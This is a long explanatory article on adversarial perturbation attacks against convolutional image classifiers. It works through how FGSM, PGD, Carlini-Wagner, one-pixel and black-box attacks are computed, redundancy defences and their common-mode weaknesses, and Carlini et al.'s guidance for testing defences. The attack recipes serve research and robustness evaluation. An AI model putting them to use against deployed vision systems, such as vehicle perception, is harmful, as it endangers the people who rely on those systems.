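# Small-perturbation attacks on convolutional neural networks and the redundancy defences against them

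## Images, convolutional networks and kinds of redundancy

An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually limited in size, that an attacker makes to an input so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In image recognition, the change can be too small for a person comparing the two pictures to notice, yet it changes the model's output from "panda" to another animal. Convolutional neural networks, a family of models for processing images, are vulnerable to such changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) lists medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and surveillance among the uses of these networks. One family of defences relies on redundancy, comparing the results from several versions of the picture, several networks or several sensors. How much this helps depends on whether one attack can make all the parts fail.

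### Images as arrays of numbers

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each colour pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, ranging from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). An image 32 pixels wide and 32 high holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually divide each number by 255, so the values lie between 0 and 1 and one brightness step equals 1/255, or about 0.004. The image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a small perturbation moves it a short distance.

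Research in this field often uses four public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 10,000 images reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, in 100 classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs, and its best-known competition used 1,000 classes. AlexNet, a convolutional network that became well known through that competition in 2012, takes an input of 224 × 224 pixels, or about 150,000 values.

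### From pixels to a label

An image classifier turns such an array into one label from a fixed list. A convolutional network does this in layers, each of which applies a set of small filters. In the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) describe a filter that covers 5 × 5 pixels in all three colours and so has 75 weights. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, then adds up the products and one more number, the bias. The result is high where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the filter. Sliding the filter across a 32 × 32 image gives 28 × 28 results, which form an activation map.

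Six filters produce six maps. The next layer treats these maps as an image with six channels instead of three colours, and applies its own filters to it. Between layers, the network applies a non-linear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Pooling layers shrink the maps. After training, filters in the first layer tend to respond to edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters. A 5 × 5 filter covers each input pixel from up to 25 positions, so changing one pixel alters many numbers in the first set of maps and more in the next.

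The last layers combine the outputs of earlier layers into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and frog are 4, 2 and 1. Softmax raises the constant e to each of these powers and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. An attacker who wants any wrong label only needs to raise one other logit above the correct one, by any margin.

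According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers, an architecture first used for language, have taken over since 2021.

Training measures error with the loss, a single number that is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Classifiers usually use the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example above, with a cat in the picture, the loss is 0.17. If the probability of "cat" fell to 0.11, the loss would rise to about 2.2. The gradient is the list of slopes showing how much the loss would rise or fall if each number in the calculation changed slightly. During training, a program computes the gradient for the weights, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images.

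An attacker can apply the same arithmetic to the pixels by holding the weights fixed, computing the slope of the loss with respect to each of the 3,072 pixel values, and changing the pixels to increase the loss. Most attacks start from this step.

Two groups published attacks of this kind in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) wanted to test security software. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, they followed gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors, and altered a handwritten "3" until a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, labelled it "7". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were trying to understand what deep networks learn. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they found that hardly perceptible changes made AlexNet label a range of photographs "ostrich". *Most Convolutional Networks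 Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy's group with the first observation, but Biggio and Roli (2017) had already objected in *Wild Patterns* that research on evading spam filters goes back to 2004. The credit seems fair for convolutional networks, though 2004 is the better date for machine learning as a whole.

### Measuring the change and its effect

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. A budget needs a way to measure size, and the field mostly uses three norms:

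- L0 counts the pixels that differ. Repainting five pixels of a 32 × 32 image gives an L0 size of 5, whatever the new colours.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root. Changing one of the 3,072 values by 0.3 and another by 0.4 gives an L2 size of 0.5.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value. With a budget of 8/255, all 3,072 values may move, each by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps.

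A value of ε means little unless the norm is also given. Shifting every value in the image by 8 steps produces a change with an L2 size of about 1.74, while turning one black pixel white produces one of about 1.73. The L2 sizes are almost equal, even though the first change spreads a faint pattern over the whole image and the second makes one bright dot.

None of the three norms measures what people notice or what an attacker could do to a real road sign. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such budgets are a highly limited model of real threats. They defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, though they note that passing the test does not guarantee robustness to any other changes.

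Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A network that gets 9,400 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images right has a clean accuracy of 94%. If an attack succeeds on 4,400 of those images, the measured robust accuracy is 50%. If a second attack succeeds on 300 of the remaining 5,000, the figure drops to 47%. Further attacks can lower this figure but not raise it, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Each figure also applies only to the budget tested. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets, because one classifier may beat another on clean images but do worse under stronger attacks.

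Results also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only some of the outputs, such as the probabilities or just the label, or none at all. Hiding the model gives only limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, compute a perturbation on the substitute and apply it to the target. If the target also misclassifies the image, researchers say the perturbation transfers.

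### The classifier inside a perception system

In a car or a robot, the classifier is one of several stages. A camera records raw light readings. Image-processing software turns them into a colour picture, correcting brightness and often reducing the size. A detector then draws a box around each object and labels it, or a classifier labels a region that an earlier step has cut out. A tracker links the boxes from one video frame to the next and estimates how each object is moving. A planner uses those estimates to choose a path and a speed.

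Most experiments on adversarial perturbations isolate the classifier and let the attacker edit its input array directly. Carlini and colleagues note that this assumption is common and often unstated. An attacker without access to the vehicle's computer would have to alter the scene itself, for example with a sticker, and the alteration would have to remain effective through image processing and changes in distance, angle and light. In a vehicle, a tracker may also smooth over a wrong label in a single frame, but one that lasts for a second can reach the planner. Robust accuracy on a test set therefore does not translate directly into an accident rate.

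### Kinds of redundancy

Designers can add redundancy at almost any of these stages. The table groups the main kinds by what the system has several of. Its last column lists what the redundant parts still have in common, because one attack could affect them all through anything they share.

| Kind | What the system has several of | What the parts still share |
|---|---|---|
| Data redundancy | Versions of one image, such as cropped, blurred or compressed copies | The original image and usually the network |
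| Model redundancy | Networks that process the same image (an ensemble) | The image, and often the training data |
| Redundancy over time | Video frames of the same scene | The network, the camera and most of the scene |
| Sensor redundancy | Sensors of the same kind (two cameras) or of different kinds (a camera and a laser scanner) | The physical scene, and often the software that merges the readings |
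| Stacked checks | Safeguards in a row, such as a detector for manipulated inputs and a run-time monitor on the outputs | The input that passes through all of them |

The system also needs a rule for using the several results. It can combine them by averaging the scores or taking a majority vote, which always produces a label. Or it can compare them and, when they disagree, abstain from giving a label and hand over to a fallback such as braking or a human operator. With three networks, an attacker has to change two results to defeat a majority vote, but if the system requires agreement, the attacker has to bring all three to the same wrong label, which is harder. The attacker can instead cause disagreement on purpose to trigger the fallback repeatedly. Biggio and Roli classify attacks that stop a system from doing its normal work as availability violations, separate from errors that go unnoticed.

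Engineers developed redundancy for parts that break at random. If two parts fail independently, the probability that both fail at once is the product of their separate probabilities, so two components that each fail once in a thousand uses will fail together once in a million. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) shows why this is attractive for automated driving. It estimates that human drivers in Germany have one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. If the tolerable rate is one-twentieth of that, then by its formulas a single system would have to drive about 15 billion kilometres without a fatal accident to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. Two independent subsystems would need roughly 260,000 failure-free kilometres each. This reduction in test distance shrinks as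 the subsystems' failures become more correlated, and in the paper's experiments with small image datasets, the errors of separate networks coincided more often than they would by chance.

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several redundant parts fail together. Two computers that run the same faulty program will crash on the same input, and a low sun can blind two cameras mounted side by side. Designers guard against this by giving the parts separate power supplies, separately written software or sensors that work on different physical principles. These measures address accidental causes, but an attacker who knows the design can look for whatever the parts still share and keep searching until one change defeats them all.

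Random testing gives little warning of this. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker needs only to find the failing case. Szegedy and colleagues measured a similar gap on MNIST. The network still classified 51% of the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it classified none correctly under perturbations about one-sixteenth as large that were computed for that particular network.

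The same 2013 experiments included an early test of model redundancy. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of identical design on separate halves of the MNIST training images, computed perturbations against one of them and then enlarged the perturbations by more than half. The other network misclassified 5.9% of the altered test digits before the enlargement and 43% after it, against 2.7% under random noise of the same size as the enlarged perturbations. A third network, with different layer sizes but the same training images as the attacked network, misclassified 98% after the enlargement. These were small networks without convolutional layers, so the percentages are weak evidence about modern ones. A perturbation just large enough to fool one network often leaves another unaffected, but an attacker who can make a larger perturbation, or who computes it against both networks from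 the start, may fool both.

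## How a small perturbation is computed

Computing an adversarial perturbation is an optimisation problem. The attacker can limit the size of the change and look for the one that raises the loss most, or choose a wrong label and look for the smallest change that produces it. Some methods need the network's gradient, while others need only its outputs.

### A linear example

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. The attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one value moves the score by at most 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.00157, which is negligible. But if the attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative weight, each by the full 8/255, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.00157, or about 4.8.

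Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If a coin flip decides the direction of each change, the total is zero on average. Its typical size is its standard deviation, which is √3,072 × 0.00157, or about 0.09, because the variances of independent terms add up. The total grows in proportion to the number of inputs when the changes are aligned, but only in proportion to the square root of that number when they are random. Here the aligned total is √3,072, or about 55, times the typical random total. Fewer than one random pattern in a million would move this score by more than 0.44.

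If the score is the lead of "cat" over "dog" and equals 2, random noise within the budget will practically never reverse that lead, but an aligned change reverses it with a budget of about 3.3 brightness steps. The factor of 55 assumes that all weights have the same absolute value. Otherwise, the factor is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by their L2 norm, which is at most √3,072, or about 55. Pixels that are already almost black or white also reduce the effect, because they can change only slightly in one direction.

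### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) carried this reasoning over to neural networks in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A deep network has no single list of weights for its pixels, so they used the gradient of the loss at the image in question instead. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

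x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇L the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, which makes sense under an L∞ budget because the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. To obtain a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

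On a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the L∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. On deep networks, FGSM only approximates the most damaging change, but with the same budget it still made a network of maxout units (an alternative to the ReLU) misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That budget is a quarter of the brightness range, so the change is visible, but people can still read the digits. A much smaller change can be enough for photographs. Changing each value in an ImageNet picture by about one brightness step altered the label that GoogLeNet, a large convolutional network, gave it.

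### Projected gradient descent

FGSM measures the slopes once, at the original image, and relies on them all the way to the edge of the budget. In a real network the slopes change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures the slopes again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) popularised it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The procedure has four parts:

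1. Random start: add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Step: compute the gradient at the current image and move each value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Projection: if a value is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, set it to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat the step and the projection a fixed number of times, and if time allows, begin again from another random start.

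The formula for one round is xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y))), where Π is the projection. For example, suppose a pixel's original value is 100, the budget is 8 brightness levels and α is 2. If the random start puts the value at 105 and the slope is positive, the value rises to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If changes elsewhere in the image later reverse the slope, the value drops to 106.

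The random start matters because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and a climb from one point may end on a low one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only the gradient of the loss would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. The experiment also provides little evidence about networks whose gradients are misleading.

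*Evasion Attacks*, a teaching study by Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), compared the two attacks on a small convolutional MNIST network. Its PGD attack used 20 steps of size 0.01.

| Budget ε (L∞) | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 98.63% | 98.63% |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% |

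At the smallest budget, the slopes hardly change within the permitted range, so one step of FGSM works as well as twenty steps of PGD. At a budget of 0.15, testing with FGSM alone would have made the network look almost twice as robust as it was. The PGD figures may also overstate the network's robustness at the larger budgets. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel value by at most 0.2, so with a budget of 0.30 many pixel values cannot get from a random start to the far edge of the permitted range.

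### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD use a fixed budget. Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen label, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) made that search much more effective in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their L2 attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. The second is a penalty that remains until the network gives the target label t:

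f(x′) = max(largest logit other than t's − logit of t, −κ)

With the earlier logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog, and "dog" as the target, the penalty is 4 − 2 = 2. It reaches zero when the "dog" logit equals the "cat" logit. If κ = 0, the penalty cannot fall any further, so the optimiser can then improve the objective only by shrinking the change. With a larger κ, the penalty keeps falling until "dog" leads by κ, which produces a more confident mistake but requires a larger perturbation.

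The constant c sets the weight given to progress towards the target label relative to distance from the original image. If c is too small, the image doesn't change. If c is too large, distance has little effect on the result. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. They keep pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing each value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel.

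Much of the attack's strength comes from using logits in the penalty. In a comparison of seven penalties on MNIST, the best produced perturbations about a third as large as those from the worst, the ordinary training loss. The difference arises because softmax probabilities change much less evenly than logits. The target's probability is almost zero close to the clean image and hardly responds to small changes there, but it responds strongly near the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner measured average slopes of about one-millionth near the clean image and one-half near the boundary, so no single value of c suits the whole search.

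This also let the attack defeat defensive distillation, a training method that made the logits so large that computed slopes of the loss often rounded to exactly zero. Earlier attacks then had no slope to follow, but the new attack found an adversarial example for every image tested.

Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average L2 change of 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong label on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool, an earlier attack, needed 0.85. It repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. Rounding to whole brightness levels can undo perturbations this small, so Carlini and Wagner rounded every result and, where necessary, repaired it one pixel value at a time.

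Carlini and Wagner built similar attacks for the L0 and L∞ norms. The L0 attack repeatedly freezes the pixel that contributes least, stopping when changes to the remaining pixels are no longer enough to succeed. The L∞ attack penalises every change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold. They claimed that on ImageNet, flipping the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one brightness step, was enough to obtain any desired label. But the averages they reported were about one step for the easiest of 100 sampled labels, one and a half for a random label and two and a half for the hardest. The L2 and L∞ attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, but never more than a few minutes per image.

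### Attacks without gradients

A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient, but can estimate it if the system returns probabilities. The attacker records the loss with one pixel value set slightly above and then equally far below its original value, and divides the difference between the two losses by the difference between the two pixel values to estimate the slope for that pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a full gradient takes 6,144 queries and a 20-step PGD attack takes about 123,000. Attackers use far fewer queries by changing many pixels at once along random directions, but the resulting estimate is rougher.

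If the system returns only a label, small changes to the image usually don't alter it. The attacker can instead start from an image that the system already labels wrongly. To attack a picture of a cat, the attacker takes a photograph that gets the label "dog" and blends the two. If the half-and-half blend still gets "dog", the next blend contains more of the cat, and otherwise it contains less. Ten such queries locate the boundary where the label changes, with an error of about a thousandth of the distance between the two original images. The attacker then tries small random moves along the boundary and keeps those that bring the image closer to the cat without losing the wrong label.

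The one-pixel attack, introduced in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), is a gradient-free search that changes only one pixel. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels, each with about 16.8 million possible colours, so there are about 17 billion possible changes. Su and colleagues searched them with differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions. Each candidate consists of five numbers: two coordinates and the new red, green and blue values. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the population has 400 candidates. The program makes a new candidate by adding part of the difference between two existing ones to a third, and keeps it if it does better than the one it would replace. In an untargeted attack, a candidate is better if it gives the correct class a lower probability.

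Su and colleagues reported that changing one pixel could move 68.36% of test images from the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10, and 16.04% of those from ImageNet, to at least one wrong class. On ImageNet, the average confidence in the wrong label was only 22.91%. The success rate depends heavily on which version of CIFAR-10 is used. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) lists rates of 64% to 72% for three networks on the Kaggle images but only 23% to 35% on the original dataset. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) used a stricter count that excluded images the network already misclassified.

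A one-pixel change is small only in the L0 sense. Its L2 size can reach 1.73, ten times the average Carlini and Wagner needed on CIFAR-10 when they could adjust every pixel. A follow-up, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), spread the change over five pixels and penalised large changes during the search. This reduced the average change to about 19 brightness steps per colour value, which is harder to see.

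### AutoAttack

With so many methods and settings, a researcher can easily choose a weak attack by accident and report too high a robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020) addressed this in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Their AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that runs without any tuning:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary classification loss.
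- Targeted APGD-DLR tries nine wrong labels in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. Its loss divides one gap between logits by another, so multiplying every logit by 100 does not change it. Large logits therefore cannot flatten the slopes, as they did under defensive distillation.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary of each of nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help.

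An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, so attacks that succeed on different images give a lower robust accuracy together than any of them alone. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that gradient masking does not affect Square Attack, which makes it a different kind of check.

AutoAttack has become a common benchmark for defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. The fixed settings make results comparable between laboratories, but they also mean that AutoAttack is not adaptive, because it does not adjust to how a particular defence works. A defence that adds randomness or steps without a usable gradient may need an attack designed specifically for it.

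### Near-linearity as an explanation

Researchers still disagree about why such perturbations exist. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the linear example mostly explains them. Engineers choose units such as the ReLU because they behave almost linearly, which makes networks easy to train. But an attacker can exploit a nearly linear function of thousands of inputs by changing each input slightly, so that all the changes push the output in the same direction. FGSM's success supports this view, since the method assumes linearity and would fail if the slopes at the image gave no information about the network's behaviour nearby. In further support, Carlini and Wagner found that the logit of the target class rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9.

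*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against the linear explanation. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined together, and the paper computed exactly which pieces a straight line through the input space crosses. The original image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and lines in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, which seems too strong. If the pieces along a line have similar slopes, the network's output can still be almost linear along it, which would agree with Carlini and Wagner's measurement. But the result rules out the simplest version of the explanation, in which the image and its adversarial version share one linear piece. PGD's advantage over FGSM also shows that bends in the function matter at larger perturbation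 budgets.

High dimension alone does not make a linear classifier fragile, either. Suppose that in the earlier example, typical images of the two classes differed by 0.2 in every pixel value, always in the direction of the weights. Their scores would differ by about 31, so a boundary halfway between them would be about 15 from each. An aligned perturbation that shifts the score by 4.8 would not cross that boundary. The perturbation succeeds only if training produces a classifier whose margin is small compared with its total sensitivity, and near-linearity does not explain why training produces such a classifier.

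### Exponential misalignment

In their March 2026 preprint *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed a geometric answer. They studied the set of all possible images, including meaningless ones, that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They hypothesised that this set spreads through so much of the image space that every picture is close to part of the "cat" region. People recognise cats in only a tiny part of that space. The researchers call this mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

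To sample a region, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence in the class passed 90%. They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The first, the participation ratio, measures how evenly the samples vary across directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, the ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ². If the variance is equal in 20 directions and zero in all others, the ratio is 20. The second uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, and tends to be too low when the dimension is high.

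For natural CIFAR-10 images of one class, the participation ratio was about 10. For a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The nearest-neighbour estimates were about 20 for the images and at least 500 for the network. The pattern was similar on ImageNet and for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. With full-size inputs, CLIP's regions had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and a caption of random letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

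Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. More robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, which lay farther from random starting points. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. In their lowest-dimensional classes, some samples that had started as noise were recognisable as dogs, horses or deer.

The correlation does not establish that high dimension causes the vulnerability. The starting points are noise images that already vary in all 3,072 dimensions. On a fragile network, a tiny perturbation makes the network confidently classify almost any of them as a cat, and the end points keep nearly all of their original variety. On a robust network, the perturbation has to be larger and reshapes the image. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how easy the network is to fool. The estimates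 describe the shape of the region where confidence is above 90%, since strictly every such region has all 3,072 dimensions: any small enough change to an image inside it leaves the confidence above 90%.

The paper also models the region as an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. As d rises from near zero to 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. The model reproduces the trend of real attacks but not their scale. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, which is four times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

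### Redundant features as a necessary condition

*One Bit Matters* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2018) connects the problem to redundancy, meaning information in a network's features that it does not need to determine the class. This differs from redundancy in the engineering sense, such as a spare camera. In one example, a tiny network must report whether two binary inputs are equal, but it also receives an irrelevant third input. Of nine settings of the weights on that third input, only the one that made the network ignore it completely gave no errors.

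Their theorem divides a classifier into a feature extractor T and a decision rule that uses the features. It assumes that T is sufficient, meaning that the features keep all the information the image X contains about the class Y. The redundancy of the features is

R = H(T(X)) − H(Tₘᵢₙ(X))

where H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record something, and Tₘᵢₙ is the sufficient extractor with the lowest entropy. The theorem states that if adversarial examples exist, T cannot be this minimal extractor, so R is greater than zero. For the proof, Wang and colleagues build a new extractor that gives every adversarial image the features of some ordinary image. The new extractor produces fewer distinct features and so has lower entropy. If it is still sufficient, T was not minimal.

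The proof has two gaps. First, it gives no justification for the claim that the new extractor is sufficient, and giving an altered image of a cat the features of an arbitrary picture could destroy information about the class. Second, it works only if adversarial images occur in the data with nonzero probability, since images that never occur contribute nothing to the entropy.

The second gap matters because redundancy is not always necessary for an adversarial example, as a counterexample shows. Suppose an image is a single pixel with the value 0.45 for one class and 0.55 for the other, both classes are equally likely, and the only feature is whether the pixel is brighter than 0.5. That feature is one bit, exactly what the task requires, so R is zero. Yet raising 0.45 to 0.51 changes the label, so the altered image is an adversarial example under the paper's definition for any budget of 0.06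 or more.

A weaker claim still holds, that sensitivity to irrelevant inputs lets an attacker shift the output further. In the linear example, setting half of the weights to zero would halve the largest possible shift, from 4.8 to 2.4. If the discarded pixels carried no information about the class, the classifier would be no less accurate. Wang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the claim. When they retrained networks on increasing shares of adversarial images, the networks became more accurate under attack and the entropy of their last-layer features fell.

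They also proposed detecting attacks by measuring the input's complexity, but the results were much less encouraging. On MNIST, FGSM raised the average compressed size of an image from 431 to 504 bytes. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack raised it from 741.36 to 741.56 bytes, a difference far too small to identify an altered image.

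## How to test a defence: Carlini et al. 2019

Many defences have looked strong in their developers' own tests and failed only once someone built a better attack. In February 2019, nine researchers at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen released guidance on avoiding this, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The group included inventors of the FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. The paper sets out principles for testing and a checklist of common mistakes that Carlini and colleagues intended to keep up to date. It proposes no new attack or defence.

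### Reasons to test against an attacker

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for studying robustness. The most obvious is security, because someone may gain from fooling a spam filter, an ad blocker or a malware detector. They add that few people may have a financial motive to attack self-driving cars, although papers often use that example.

Another reason is to find rare failures. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a one-in-a-billion failure (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000), and raising that chance to 95% would take about three billion trials. If a capable attacker cannot cause a failure, random variation probably won't either. This applies only to variation the attacker was free to imitate, so an attack limited to 8/255 provides no evidence about how a network handles fog.

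The third reason is scientific, because robustness measures a difference between human and machine vision that accuracy on unaltered images does not. Some networks match people on ordinary images but do no better than guessing, or far worse, after changes that a person would barely notice.

The design of a test depends on its purpose. A spam filter may face attackers who cannot see the model, whereas a worst-case test of a car's vision system should give the attacker every advantage.

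### Threat models

A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without one, because an attacker with no limits could replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, or alter the network's weights.

The attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong label or one particular label. Sometimes one kind of error matters much more than another. A malware detector's owner, for example, worries mainly about malicious programs that pass as harmless. For images, the attacker's capability is usually a limit on the size of the perturbation, measured in a chosen norm.

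Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. A defender may likewise keep something secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every image qualify, provided the attacker is assumed to know their distribution. A fixed random vector added to the network's outputs does not, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. By the same standard, the identity of the networks in an ensemble would hardly qualify, since replacing them means training new ones.

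Attackers must also keep to the threat model. If a paper claims that its defence withstands changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, only a successful attack within that limit refutes the claim. An attack that exceeds the limit may still show that the defence has little practical use.

### Two definitions of robustness

Carlini and colleagues give two common definitions. The first is the average worst-case loss within the budget:

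E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε

Here E is the average over images x with correct labels y, f is the model, and D measures the distance between the original image and the altered one. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, this is the error rate under a perfect attack, or 1 minus the true robust accuracy. The second definition is the average distance to the nearest adversarial example:

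E[ min D(x, x′) ], over all x′ that the model misclassifies

Average distance to the nearest adversarial example and accuracy under a fixed perturbation budget can rank networks differently. Suppose that on three test images, network A has its nearest adversarial examples at L∞ distances of 9, 9 and 9 brightness steps, and network B has them at 2, 2 and 29. B has the larger average distance, 11 against 9, but with a budget of 8 steps, A withstands every attack and B fails on two of the three images. The median distance, which Carlini and colleagues also mention, is 9 for A and 2 for B.

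Calculating either quantity exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers estimate it with attacks, and a weak attack flatters the defence on both measures.

Carlini and colleagues regard norm-bounded attacks as a minimum test, and the right norm and budget depend on the data. If every input is a 0 or a 1, counting changed inputs with L0 makes more sense than using L∞. In malware detection, the change need not be small, as long as the program still does its damage. Some budgets for images make robustness impossible. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On MNIST, half of the digits have a digit with another label within an L2 distance of 9, which rules out any claim that the median distance to an adversarial example is larger. For defences that promise robustness in general, Carlini and colleagues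 also recommend testing rotations, shifts, common image corruptions and random noise, without training the defence on them.

### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

An attack's default settings suit the defences its inventors tested it on, and the attack may fail on a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness. Carlini et al. therefore consider adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, the most important part of any evaluation. They advise developers to ask why existing attacks might work badly on their defence, and then build one that works better.

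Gradient masking is the standard example. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. A tiny change almost never alters the rounded value, so the computed slope is zero and PGD leaves the image at its random starting point. But with a budget of 8 brightness steps, an attacker can push about a quarter of the values across a rounding threshold in the desired direction, and each of those values jumps by 32. If the values are evenly spread, the average shift is 8 steps, the same as without rounding. In the linear example with 3,072 weights, the largest total shift would still be about 4.8, so the adversarial examples still exist even though PGD cannot find them.

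Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking. Some steps, such as rounding, have no usable slope. Randomness makes the slope differ from one run to the next. Long chains of computation can shrink the slope almost to zero or make it enormous. They developed or adapted an attack for each.

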